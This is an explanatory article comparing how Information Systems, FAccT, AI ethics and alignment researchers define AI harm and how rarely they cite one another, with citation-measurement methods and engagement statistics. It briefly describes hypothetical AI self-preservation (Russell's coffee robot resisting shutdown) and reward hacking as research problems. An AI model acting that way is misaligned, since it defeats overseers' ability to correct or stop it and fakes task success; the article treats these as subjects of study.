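# Why research communities studying AI harms barely cite one another

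## The four communities and what each means by harm

Several academic communities study the harms of artificial intelligence (AI), and they mostly attend different conferences and publish in different places. Information Systems, a discipline based mostly in business schools, studies how organisations adopt and use computing. FAccT is the Association for Computing Machinery's Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, together with the researchers around it. AI ethics studies the moral and social acceptability of AI. Technical alignment researchers use machine learning and theory to work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

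An AI harm is damage to people, groups, organisations or society that comes from building an AI system, using it or losing control of it. This deliberately broad definition is close to the one in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which calls a system harmless if it can reach its goal without negative consequences for individuals, organisations or society. That wording omits groups, but a hiring system can treat women worse than men without any single applicant being able to tell from her own rejection. It also omits loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system, which many alignment researchers worry about most.

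### Information Systems

Information Systems is by far the oldest of the four communities. Hirschheim and Klein (2012), in *A Glorious and Not-So-Short History of the Information Systems Field*, date it to the 1960s, when companies were installing mainframes and no existing discipline dealt specifically with computers in organisations. The field drew on computer science, management theory, operations research and accounting. Gordon Davis and colleagues started a doctoral programme at the University of Minnesota in 1967. In the United States the field settled in business schools, while in Europe it often joined informatics departments.

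This community has mixed its methods nearly from the start. The Minnesota group ran ten laboratory experiments over eight years on how computer systems affect managers' decisions. In Britain, Enid Mumford, who had talked to miners at the coal face about their work, argued that designers should plan a computer system and the jobs around it together. Quantitative work dominated at first, but later meetings in Manchester, Copenhagen and Philadelphia made room for interviews, case studies and other qualitative research.

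Information systems has a large annual meeting, the International Conference on Information Systems, but its leading journals carry special weight. In 2007 a group of senior professors, the College of Senior Scholars, chose a "basket" of six premier journals to make tenure and promotion decisions more consistent. They added two more in 2011 and three in 2023, according to the Association for Information Systems, the field's academic body. The basket includes *MIS Quarterly* and *Information Systems Research*. The professors explain in the association's *Senior Scholars' List of Premier Journals* that they concentrated on behavioural, business-oriented research and left out multidisciplinary outlets. They also encourage interdisciplinary work and tell departments to add other journals where that makes sense, but the list itself does not cover papers at FAccT.

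Information systems research was late to study harm as a subject in its own right. Early sceptics included Russell Ackoff, whose "Management Misinformation Systems" (1967) attacked the false assumptions behind the systems firms were then building, but the field mostly studied benefits. Ågerfalk, Conboy and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Information Systems*, report a talk in which Patrick Mikalef, a professor in Norway, complained of this focus on benefits and added that the AI failures in the press are only a small part of the total.

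Researchers in the field use the phrase "dark side" for the bad effects of technology, especially those that nobody intended when an organisation adopted it. Older examples include technostress (the strain of using technology), compulsive use and loss of privacy. *Thinking responsibly about responsible AI and 'the dark side' of AI*, the editorial for a special issue, extended the idea to AI. In a typical study from that issue, Giermindl and colleagues (2021) examined people analytics, which is software that analyses data about employees to help manage them. They warned that it can make decisions about staff more opaque and take those decisions away from people who could be held accountable for them.

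The editors also pointed out that the harm a bias does depends on when in a career it occurs, whereas most studies of bias look at one decision, such as one phase of recruitment. In a hypothetical thirty-year career, a small bias in the last two years might cost someone a bonus, while the same bias in the first two might end the career. The editors conceded that empirical studies of responsible AI inside organisations were still scarce, but the example gives a fair idea of how the field thinks about harm, as something that unfolds at work after the software has arrived.

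### FAccT

FAccT began as a workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, which Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised in December 2014 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They started from a White House review of "big data", which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody meant them to. They wanted to know how a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, could stay accurate without discriminatory bias, and which mathematical definitions of fairness were worth having. The programme also included legal and normative questions.

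The workshop grew into a conference, first held in February 2018 at New York University's law school. By FAccT's own account, the first programme had 17 peer-reviewed papers, and the intended audience included computer scientists, statisticians, social scientists and lawyers. The conference joined the ACM in 2019 and took its present name after the 2020 meeting. The programme chairs of FAccT (2026) accepted 325 papers.

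One of the two papers that won awards in 2018 is a good example of this work. In it, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues studied a risk-prediction tool that helps staff on a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to follow up. They tested the tool's fairness statistically and described the child-protection service using it. A co-chair of the programme committee praised that combination as the kind of work the conference was meant to encourage. The other winning paper was much more mathematical and analysed how much accuracy a classifier must lose to be fair.

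Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, read and classified the 224 papers from the conference's first four years. Fairness was a topic in 69 percent of them. About 61 percent were science or engineering papers, 30 percent came from the humanities, social sciences and arts, and 10 percent were law (a paper could count in more than one category). Most of the fairness papers dealt with differences in outcomes between social groups, and few asked whether the procedure itself was fair. So the standard FAccT harm, at least up to 2021, was a system that gives one group worse results than another. The focus has probably broadened since, as Laufer and colleagues found that legal, social-science and ethics papers were becoming more common over the four years.

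### AI ethics

AI ethics is harder to define because it had no founding workshop and belongs to no single field. Roytburg and Miller trace it to critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies (the social study of how people make and use technology). AI ethics has two main strands.

Philosophers and other theorists argue about what people affected by AI systems are owed, and who is responsible for outcomes nobody chose. The harms they discuss need not affect anyone's finances or health. For example, the editors of the dark-side issue cite Floridi and Cowls (2019) for the worry that AI reduces human agency and freedom.

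People in the other strand write and compare guidelines. By 2020 companies, governments and charities had produced so many sets of AI principles that researchers were studying the sets themselves. A typical survey, by Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, documented 38 such initiatives. An expert group appointed by the European Commission held an open consultation and then set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI. In this strand a harm is usually the breach of a principle, such as transparency or accountability, which makes harms easy to name but rather hard to measure.

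Many counts treat AI ethics and FAccT as one community. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) builds its "AI ethics" collection from 942 FAccT papers and 833 papers from AIES, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Both conferences date from 2018, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh regard them as the two main venues for what is now called AI ethics. The choice is reasonable and practical, since conference proceedings give a clean list of papers. But it leaves out philosophers who publish only in philosophy journals, and merging AI ethics with FAccT hides whether the two groups read each other. There is a hint that they may not in a survey by Laufer and colleagues, where one of 60 respondents complained of a "lack of integration between FAccT and philosophical community" and blamed the technical character of FAccT's work.

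### Technical alignment research

Technical alignment research grew out of a worry about machines much more capable than those of the time. Roytburg and Miller trace it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both wrote about existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Bostrom argued that the possible results of superintelligence are so extreme, for good or ill, that aligning it has to come first. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic and believes that any superintelligence built with current methods will escape control and kill everyone.

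In the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020), Francis Rhys Ward borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that shows why the problem might be technical. A robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop anyone who tries, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. The trouble comes from a goal that omits nearly everything else people care about.

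In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues turned such worries into a research agenda for machine learning, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It set out five problems:

- negative side effects, or damage that a system does on the way to its goal;
- reward hacking, where a system scores well on its measure of success without doing what the measure was for;
- scalable oversight, or how people can supervise work that is too costly or difficult to check in full;
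- safe exploration, or how a system can learn by trial and error without disastrous errors;
- robustness to distributional shift, or good behaviour in conditions unlike those of training.

The list mattered because researchers could run experiments on all five with the systems they already had. Four years later, Ward called the paper a seminal overview.

Much of the field's best-known work since then concerns training on human judgements. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) treats four highly cited papers as canonical, and three of them describe ways to train a model on people's preferences or feedback. A team at Geodesic Research examined pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a vast body of text, in a more recent study, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). The team found that how AI systems behave in that text can influence how well aligned the resulting model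 is. Part of the work used hundreds of thousands of specially written stories about AI. In this research, harm means a tendency of the model itself, which researchers try to catch before anyone gets hurt.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the same contrast across their whole collection. Ethics papers dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while safety papers focused mostly on anticipating risks from what AI systems can do. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to trace harm to a badly specified objective, and ethics researchers to social and technical systems that reproduce old inequalities.

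Alignment researchers work in universities, AI companies and independent institutes, and much of their writing never goes through a journal or conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could find no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, and had to collect preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) say that people spread their ideas over different media to exchange them faster, and that newcomers then struggle to find their way in. The project's two largest sources of articles, according to its summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, were the preprint server arXiv and the Alignment Forum, a website that opened in October 2018. The Forum's founders, quoted on the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page, wanted an online hub where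 leading researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could join the field. Plenty of safety work is still peer reviewed. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 purely "safety" papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025.

"AI safety" usually covers alignment research along with work on robustness and on interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside a model. Ward points out that it can also mean safety engineering, an older field whose members gather evidence that a particular aircraft system or robot meets its safety requirements. Figures for "AI safety" therefore only roughly describe alignment researchers.

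### One hiring tool, four questions

Suppose a large employer buys an AI tool that reads job applications and rejects most of them before a person sees them. A real hiring application at Amazon was biased against women, and the dark-side issue's editors list it among the cases that made fairness a concern for managers.

An Information Systems researcher would ask how the tool changed the recruiters' work and who in the company is now responsible for a wrongful rejection. A FAccT researcher would want the rejection rates by gender and ethnicity, and would ask whether an outsider could check them. An ethicist might ask whether an employer may leave this judgement to a machine at all, and what explanation it owes the people it rejects. An alignment researcher would ask whether the model has learned to pick good employees or only to imitate whatever scored well in training, and whether it would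 behave the same way on applications unlike those in its training data.

These questions are about the same rejected applicant, and their answers depend on each other. For example, if recruiters routinely overrule the tool, an audit of its scores gives a poor picture of who gets hired. So it matters whether the people asking one question know what the others have found. The usual charge is that the four communities barely cite one another, which can be checked by counting citations. If they seldom do, why, and how much work is repeated and how many harms are missed as a result?

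## How to measure whether one community cites another

Researchers who measure citations between two fields may count any of several things, and their results can conflict.

### What there is to count

The most direct evidence is a paper from one community citing a paper from another. A citation is evidence in only one direction. If a FAccT audit of hiring software cites an Information Systems study of recruiters, that is evidence that Information Systems research reached FAccT, but not that FAccT research reached Information Systems.

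Reference lists also support two less direct measures. Nicolaisen's *Citation Analysis* traces bibliographic coupling to Kessler in 1963 and co-citation to Marshakova and Small in 1973. Bibliographic coupling links two papers that cite the same earlier work. An alignment paper and a FAccT paper that both cite a standard machine-learning textbook are linked this way, even if neither group has heard of the other. Co-citation links two works when a later paper cites both, so it mostly reflects how third parties see them. For example, White (2014), in *Disciplinarity and the Rhetoric of Science*, found that 67 of 156 articles citing Alan Gross's work on scientific rhetoric also cited the sociologist Bruno Latour. That places Gross close to the sociology of science, but it doesn't show whether Latour ever read Gross.

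Other researchers look at who writes papers together. Roytburg and Miller prefer co-authorship because they see it as fuller engagement than a citation and find citations noisy. It is a demanding test, since people can read each other for years without writing anything together. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) says Roytburg and Miller studied "citation patterns" and found high citation homophily, meaning that authors mostly cite their own side, but they counted co-authors, so their percentages are not citation rates.

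Shared vocabulary is the easiest thing to count. Shukla, Terziyan and Tiihonen (2025), in *Exploring semantic relationships and cross-disciplinary influences*, searched the Web of Science database for papers in one field that mention another. In 2024, 17.21 percent of papers classed as Information Systems mentioned AI, and 1.63 percent of AI papers mentioned Information Systems. But a paper can mention a field without citing it, and can cite work that uses different words. Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, mapped three technical fields twice, once by the similarity of abstracts and once by reference lists. Citations crossed between fields 35 to 100 percent more often than similarity links did, so a map based on wording alone would have exaggerated the separation.

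### Correcting for size

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small community makes 1,000 references in a year, a large one makes 10,000, and each cites the other 50 times. The raw counts are equal, but the small community gives 5 percent of its references to the large one, while the large one gives only 0.5 percent of its references to the small one. These shares don't account for how much each community publishes. If the large community publishes ten times as many papers, it produces about 91 percent of the papers available to cite, and the small one about 9 percent. Each then receives from the other roughly an eighteenth of the references that its size would predict, so they neglect each other equally.

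Size dominates real data too. *Quantifying the higher-order influence of scientific publications* (2020) found a correlation above 0.9 between the size of a discipline and the citations flowing in and out of it. The usual remedy is to divide the observed share of references by the expected share:

ratio = (share of A's references that go to B) ÷ (B's share of the literature that A could have cited)

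A ratio of 1 means A cites B as often as it would if it chose references at random. If FAccT papers were 20 percent of the citable literature on AI harms but made up only 2 percent of the references in alignment papers, the ratio would be 0.1.

The share of citations expected by chance can be surprisingly small. *Whose Safety?* (2026) analyses 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and only 2.5 percent of them come from the three ethics conferences in the set, which include FAccT and AIES. If references were picked at random from these papers, 2.5 percent would be to ethics-conference papers. An observed share of 2 percent would therefore be close to chance, even though it sounds like neglect.

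The same problem affects the figures for Information Systems and AI. The 17.21 percent figure is more than ten times the 1.63 percent figure, but AI is also a much more popular subject. If papers in general mention AI about ten times as often as Information Systems, nearly all of the asymmetry disappears. Shukla and colleagues gave a formula for this correction but could not apply it, because the databases' keywords were too inconsistent to give reliable overall rates. Their result shows that Information Systems researchers often write about AI, but it is weaker evidence that AI researchers ignore Information Systems in particular.

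### A worked example

The table below shows the calculation for all four communities, again with invented numbers. Each column heading gives that community's share of the citable papers on AI harms. Each cell gives the share of the row community's references that go to the column community, followed by the ratio of observed to expected citation. The calculation includes only references to the four communities' papers on AI harms.

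| Citing community | Information Systems (30%) | FAccT (20%) | AI ethics (10%) | Alignment (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Systems | 75%; 2.5 | 10%; 0.5 | 11%; 1.1 | 4%; 0.1 |
| FAccT | 3%; 0.1 | 70%; 3.5 | 15%; 1.5 | 12%; 0.3 |
| AI ethics | 6%; 0.2 | 30%; 1.5 | 52%; 5.2 | 12%; 0.3 |
| Alignment | 1%; 0.03 | 2%; 0.1 | 2%; 0.2 | 95%; 2.4 |

In the top row, Information Systems authors cite AI ethics slightly more than its size predicts, FAccT half as much as predicted, and alignment research hardly at all. FAccT authors give similar shares of their references to AI ethics (15 percent) and alignment (12 percent), but there are four times as many alignment papers as AI ethics papers, so the ratio for alignment is much lower. AI ethics and FAccT authors cite each other 1.5 times as much as predicted, making them the closest pair in the table. Alignment authors rarely cite any of the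 other communities.

Some relationships are one-sided, which a single figure for the distance between two communities would not show. Information Systems authors cite FAccT at 0.5, while FAccT authors cite Information Systems at only 0.1.

The ratios on the diagonal, which show how much each community cites itself, are hard to compare because the maximum depends on the community's size. A community that cites only itself has a ratio of 10 if it makes up 10 percent of the literature, but only 2.5 if it makes up 40 percent. AI ethics has the highest ratio, 5.2, because it is small, and almost half of its references go elsewhere. Alignment's 2.4 is close to its maximum, so alignment is much more inward-looking than AI ethics. The percentage of a community's references that go to its own work is a better way to compare self-citation.

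A ratio below 1 is normal because nobody picks references at random, so it doesn't by itself show that two communities barely cite each other. *Co-citations in context* (2019) found that a model in which authors choose references at random from every discipline, in proportion to its size, fitted real citations poorly. A model that limited the random choices to a paper's own disciplinary network fitted better. Researchers call these randomised versions of the data null models, and a study's conclusion can depend on which one they choose.

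Comparison with other pairs of fields is probably more informative. Muntakim and colleagues calculated these ratios from the real reference lists of papers published between 2022 and 2024. Language-processing papers cited computer-vision papers at 0.06, and vision papers cited language papers at 0.11, although the two technical fields share many methods and have no well-known quarrel. A ratio of 0.1 between alignment and FAccT would therefore be low, but it would not be evidence of anything unusual. Citation between vision and machine learning was clearly asymmetric in the same data, with vision papers citing machine-learning papers at 1.12 and machine-learning papers citing vision papers at 0.65.

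### Choices that change the answer

Before counting citations, a researcher has to decide which papers belong to which community. The simplest way is to sort them by venue, which works well for FAccT but badly for alignment. *Whose Safety?* treats the big machine-learning and language-processing conferences as the home of most peer-reviewed technical safety work, but most papers at those conferences have nothing to do with safety. Database categories have a similar problem. The Web of Science category that Shukla and colleagues used, "Computer Science, Information Systems", had 28,815 papers in 2024. That is far more than a business-school discipline with eleven premier journals is likely to produce, so the category must include a lot of other computing research.

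Roytburg and Miller classified papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They kept papers that matched at least one keyword and had a language model discard those that weren't really about either subject. A paper's score was the number of its safety matches divided by all its matches, so 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything between was "mixed". This method finds safety papers wherever they appeared, but it makes their classification depend on vocabulary. A paper on why a model rejected a job applicant might count as ethics if it uses the word "transparency" and as safety if it uses "interpretability". The mixed papers, 9.5 percent of the total, are presumably the most likely to cite both sides, so a study that compared only the pure papers would leave out many of the papers that connect the two communities.

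The boundary between communities looks fairly sharp when papers are assigned to them, but rather blurred when authors are assigned instead. Among people with at least two papers in the collection, 51 percent had papers in more than one community.

Preprints and forum posts matter most for alignment, because so much of its writing appears only there. Roytburg and Miller left preprints out. They argued that papers without peer review may not represent a community well, that many preprints later appear at conferences and would count twice, and that nobody could search all of them without some prior idea of who is connected to whom. These reasons are reasonable, but leaving preprints out limits the sample to alignment researchers who publish at mainstream conferences, and they may well cite differently from those who post on the Alignment Forum.

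Publication dates can also create citation gaps. FAccT was still small in its first years, so an alignment paper from 2019 had few FAccT papers to cite. The expected share should therefore be based on the work that existed when each paper was written, with some allowance for time in review. A journal article that spent two years in review may seem to omit recent conference work that did not exist when it was submitted.

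Finally, databases are incomplete, and their gaps are larger for some fields than for others. Muntakim and colleagues started with 32,559 papers but got reference data for only 21,633 of them, about two-thirds, from the academic search service Semantic Scholar. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* that newer open databases have largely solved the old problem of patchy conference records. That may be true for leading computer-science conferences, but it helps little with forum posts. If a database covers business journals more thoroughly than alignment writing, it will miss more references from alignment to Information Systems than in the other direction, and a two-way exchange could look one-sided.

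### What a citation means

Even if the count is perfect, we still have to decide what a reference indicates. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic answer in his foreword to Garfield's *Citation Indexing*. He said that references guide readers to sources and openly acknowledge intellectual debts, which is the only way scientists can settle them. On this view, a missing citation generally means that the paper didn't draw on the other work.

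Nigel Gilbert disagreed in "Referencing as Persuasion" (1977). He thought that authors cite papers their readers already regard as important and correct to make their own claims more convincing, and that they may cite mistaken papers to attack them. White also quotes Gilbert's point that an author's choice of papers to cite displays allegiance to the part of science that thinks those papers deserve citation. An alignment researcher who has learned a lot from FAccT papers might then not cite them simply because alignment readers wouldn't be impressed.

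Nicolaisen reviews tests of these theories and finds neither fully supported. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts read 15 papers on the history of genetics and judged that they needed at least 719 references to cover the influences visible in the text. The papers had 216, or 30 percent, which counts against Merton's theory that authors cite to acknowledge their influences. Howard White found that authors cite people at every level of reputation, whereas they should favour well-known names if they cite mainly to persuade. Moed and Garfield found that authors with shorter reference lists gave a smaller share of them to authoritative works. That share should be larger if borrowing prestige were the priority.

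Many references are also perfunctory. When Moravcsik and Murugesan classified 706 references in physics papers, they judged 41 percent perfunctory and 14 percent negative. A similar study with a different scheme put the figures at 20 and 5 percent, so the categories are a matter of judgement. For *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited* (2022), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues asked 9,380 researchers in 15 fields about 17,154 of their own citations. The researchers reported that 54 percent had little or no influence on them. Citations to the most famous papers were two to three times more likely to reflect substantial influence. So if FAccT authors cited only a few famous alignment papers, it would be wrong to dismiss those references as name-dropping.

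Defenders of citation counting reply that individual quirks average out over thousands of papers. This defence works if the errors are roughly random, but not if the members of one community systematically leave out another, or cite it mainly to dismiss it. In those cases, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

Some studies look at how authors use a reference. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026) records which section of a paper each reference appears in. It found about ten in-text references per article to work outside computer science and linguistics, across 2,031 articles that combine language processing with social science. A reference in the methods section probably means the authors used something from the cited work, while one in the introduction may be a courtesy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sort papers by whether they confront the other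 field's views, build on them or only mention them.

Ideas can also spread without any citation. Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for cases where an idea becomes so familiar that authors stop naming its source, partly to avoid insulting readers who already know it. *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (Meng, Varol and Barabási, 2023) searched the full texts of physics papers for phrases tied to particular founding papers, and counted a hidden citation when a paper used the phrase without citing the source. On average, the founding papers had about as many hidden citations as ordinary ones. The paper that introduced cosmological inflation had 8.8 hidden citations for every ordinary one. The more physicists discussed a topic, the less likely they were to cite its founding paper.

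This probably hides less influence between communities than within them. Authors drop a reference because their readers know the source, and alignment readers are less likely to know a source from Information Systems. The exception would be an idea that crossed between communities long ago and became routine. For example, an alignment team might routinely check a model for demographic bias and cite nobody, or cite only a recent benchmark. For most of the physics topics that Meng and colleagues examined closely, around 60 percent of hidden citations came from papers that cited another work that cited the original. Tracing references back one more step would reveal some of this hidden influence.

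### A model from language processing

The best template for a study of the four communities is *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023), which measured how much the neighbouring field of natural language processing (computing that deals with human language) draws on other disciplines. It covered 76,745 papers from the field's main archive, with 3.1 million outgoing and 1.8 million incoming citations. An automatic classifier with 86 percent accuracy had assigned each paper that cited these or was cited by them to one or more of 23 broad fields.

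One measure allows for each field's general popularity by subtraction instead of division. It takes the share of references that language-processing papers give to a field and subtracts the average share that all fields give it. Computer science came out 73.9 percentage points above average and linguistics only 6.3 above. Psychology was among the outside fields that language researchers cited most, so a raw ranking would have made it look like a strong influence, but it was 5 points below average.

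They also summed up each year's citations in one number, the Citation Field Diversity Index:

index = 1 − Σ p²

Here p is the share of citations that go to each community, and the index is the probability that two citations picked at random go to different communities. It is 0 if every citation goes to one community, and its maximum with four communities is 0.75. In the invented table above, the AI ethics row scores 0.62 and the alignment row 0.10.

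The index for outgoing citations from language processing fell by 0.18, or about 30 percent, between 1980 and 2020, while the average across all fields rose slightly. Over the same period, the share of language processing references that were to other work in the field rose from 5 to 40 percent. The paper's headline figure, an all-time low of 0.31 in 2022, is for incoming citations.

Part of that rise must come from growth, since a bigger field has more of its own work to cite. Wahle and colleagues acknowledge this, but neither the index nor the within-field share corrects for it. By contrast, Li and colleagues examined 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences and concluded that five AI subfields, including language processing, had come to depend less on their own literature and more on outside disciplines. The two studies used different papers, periods and indicators, so it is hard to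 say which is more accurate.

### The missing four-way count

No published study appears to have counted references among all four communities. The closest studies cover two of them, merge FAccT with AI ethics, or compare Information Systems with AI research in general. Copying the method of Wahle and colleagues would not fill the gap, because FAccT and alignment papers would mostly fall into the same one of its 23 fields, computer science.

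A suitable study would start with a separate list of papers on AI harms for each community. The Information Systems list could come from the eleven premier journals and the annual conference, and the FAccT list from its proceedings. The AI ethics list would need to include philosophy journals as well as AIES, and the alignment list would need to include laboratory preprints and Alignment Forum posts as well as conference papers. Researchers would have to check a sample of the community labels by hand and repeat the analysis with borderline papers assigned to the other community. They would also have to merge each preprint with its published version and extract links from forum posts, since posts often use links in place of references.

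The researchers could then fill in the sixteen cells year by year, counting only work that was available when each paper was written. They should publish the raw counts next to the ratios and include a comparison pair, such as language processing and vision, so that readers can judge what counts as low. Cross-community references would probably be few enough for people to read a large sample in context and record whether the author used the cited work, criticised it or just mentioned it in a list.

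## How often AI safety and AI ethics papers refer to each other

The best evidence comes from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who had a language model judge how each of 3,555 safety and ethics papers treats the other field. About 25 percent of the ethics papers and 40 percent of the safety papers refer to the other field, but fewer than 3 percent on either side discuss it at any length. These figures come from the October 2026 revision of their paper, for which the model read full texts.

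### The papers and the two scales

The ethics side has 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES. The safety side has 1,780 papers and is much more mixed. The 35 organisations it draws on include Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which concentrate on safety, but also Meta, Google Research and RAND. Its papers include one from 2011 on making learning robots more robust and one from OpenAI on a faster way to generate images. When one of the authors labelled papers by the risks they address, "suboptimal modeling choices" came up 282 times and resistance to being shut down only 34 times. So technical alignment research is only part of this "safety" collection, and perhaps a fairly small part.

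The model received each paper's title, abstract and full text, and its instructions included the paper's field. It then gave the paper two scores from 1 to 4.

| Score | Engagement with the other field | Integration of the two fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never addresses it as a field | Works within one field, or treats the other only as an opponent |
| 2 | Names or cites it in passing | Uses topics or techniques from both as ingredients, or briefly acknowledges the other's concerns |
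| 3 | Discusses its positions as a major thread | Argues that the two fields' concerns are connected |
| 4 | Makes its positions, or the relationship, the central topic | Builds a joint framing, method or policy that serves both |

Discussion of the other field counts as engagement whether it is hostile or friendly, but a shared topic does not. For example, an ethics paper about training a model on human feedback gets a 1 for engagement unless it also addresses what safety researchers think or how the two fields are related. The scoring model had to support its scores with short quotations and a few sentences of explanation, and to give a yes or no for whether the paper refers to the other field at all.

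Low and high scores on the two scales give four combinations, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call modes.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 1,704 | 1,688 | 3,392 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 26 | 6 | 32 |

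Four hypothetical FAccT papers about the employer's hiring tool show how the modes differ. The first reports rejection rates by gender and never mentions safety, so it is disengaged. The second takes the mode of radical confrontation, arguing that talk of superintelligence distracts from the applicants the tool is rejecting now. The third, in the mode of compartmentalized coexistence, presents fairness and alignment as connected and uses an alignment method to make the tool fairer, but ignores alignment researchers' arguments. The fourth takes the mode that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend, critical bridging. It treats the tool's badly chosen measure of a "good employee" as both a discrimination problem and an alignment problem, and works through the arguments on both sides.

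Other researchers have started to use these categories. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which collects experts' views on research with human participants, describes them as four common forms of engagement, but only disengagement is common. It accounts for 95.4 percent of the papers, and the other three modes account for the remaining 163 papers.

### Many mentions, little discussion

Based on the percentages for mentions, roughly 440 ethics papers and 710 safety papers mention the other field, about a third of the whole collection. Only 91 papers, the confrontational and bridging ones, score high on engagement. These almost certainly mention the other field too, so about one in thirteen of the papers that mention it also discuss it. The rate is about one in nine for ethics papers and one in sixteen for safety papers.

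Safety authors mention ethics more often than ethics authors mention safety, but they don't discuss it in depth more often. In collections of almost the same size, 44 safety papers show high engagement with ethics, and 47 ethics papers show high engagement with safety.

A typical mention is brief and supports a point the author was already making. For instance, one AIES paper on cultural values in language models says that safety concerns and social discrimination are well recognised, then returns to its own subject. Such a sentence shows that the authors know the other subject exists, but not that they have read much about it.

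### Ethics papers confront more, safety papers bridge more

Among the papers that discuss the other field, 26 of the 47 ethics papers are confrontational, compared with 6 of the 44 safety papers. Safety papers outnumber ethics papers by two to one in the "compartmentalized coexistence" category and by nearly two to one in "critical bridging".

The make-up of the safety collection probably helps explain why more of its papers bridge the fields, though part of the reason may be that safety researchers are more open to the other side. The collection includes work from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose researchers write about policy, where both fields' concerns are hard to avoid. Public oversight, including audits and incident reports, is a theme in 13 of the 38 safety papers that bridge the fields but in only 1 of the 21 ethics papers that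 do. At least some of the bridging safety papers are therefore about governance rather than technical alignment.

In formal papers, at least, confrontation between the two fields is usually a side point. One ethics paper calls worries about loss of control premature, because an AI system has to work before it can work too well. Another warns policymakers about "speculative fiction masquerading as expertise". The arguments behind these remarks partly explain why the two fields are separate, but the remarks are rare. Even among ethics papers, only 1.5 percent are confrontational.

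The safety examples are odder. One rejects machine ethics, the project of building machines that make their own moral decisions. Another disputes the claim that language models cannot have beliefs. Neither does much to answer FAccT's research on discrimination. Only six safety papers are confrontational, so one or two like these noticeably change what the category means.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a model to record the 163 papers' positions on particular risks and remedies. Of 1,254 positions, 71 percent were endorsements and 26 percent were qualified or mixed. Only 17, or 1.4 percent, contested the risk or remedy. That is surprisingly few, because the model was instructed to count calling a risk overstated or a distraction as contesting it, and several confrontational papers seem to do this. Nobody compared the labels with an independent human judgement, so the apparent agreement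 deserves little weight.

### Values bring the fields together, technical work does not

AI safety and AI ethics researchers often share an interest in value alignment. A mismatch between an AI system's values and people's is a topic in 42 percent of coexistence papers, 38 percent of confrontational papers and 34 percent of bridging papers. Alignment researchers need to know what goals a system should have, and ethics researchers want to know who chose those goals. Most bridging papers argue that alignment is a question of values and power. Kush Varshney, for example, wrote in a 2024 AIES paper that nobody should assume values are universal, and that a language model's values should come from the communities where it will be used.

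"Collective Constitutional AI", presented at FAccT in 2024, asked members of the public to deliberate about how a language model should behave, then trained a model on the result. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class the paper as coexistence because it combines methods from both fields but includes little discussion of safety researchers' main concerns. It also shows a problem with sorting papers by venue. It counts as an ethics paper because FAccT published it, although the work came partly from Anthropic, one of the 35 organisations on the safety list.

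Papers in all three of the rarer modes tend to discuss which values AI systems should serve and how to govern those systems. They largely avoid technical work on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail), interpretability and estimating a model's uncertainty.

Fairness also shows this split. In each of the three rarer modes, 42 to 50 percent of papers treat discrimination and related harms as a risk, compared with 35 percent of disengaged papers. But only 18 to 25 percent work on fairness methods, compared with 30 percent of disengaged papers. The gap is wider for transparency and explanation methods, which 3 to 10 percent of papers in the rarer modes work on, compared with 19 percent of disengaged papers. These differences are not individually statistically significant after allowing for the number of comparisons, but their direction is the same in all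 three modes.

Researchers who discuss the other field tend to name discrimination as a harm but leave fixing it to researchers who don't discuss the other field. It is hard to say what the safety figures mean for technical alignment research in particular, because the safety collection also includes general machine-learning and governance papers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't report the rates separately. Removing the general machine-learning papers would probably raise the collection's rate of engagement, while removing the governance papers would probably lower it.

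The study found that confrontational, coexistence and bridging papers cover similar themes. It grouped their content into 15 themes, and the share of papers differed significantly between modes for only one, the openness and security of models. But with just 32 confrontational papers, only a large difference would have reached significance. The difference in doubts about how people frame AI, for example, was not significant but looks real. These doubts appear in 28 percent of confrontational papers and 24 percent of bridging papers, which discuss the other field, but in only 4 percent of coexistence papers, which merely combine topics.

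### Disengaged papers are not all refusing to engage

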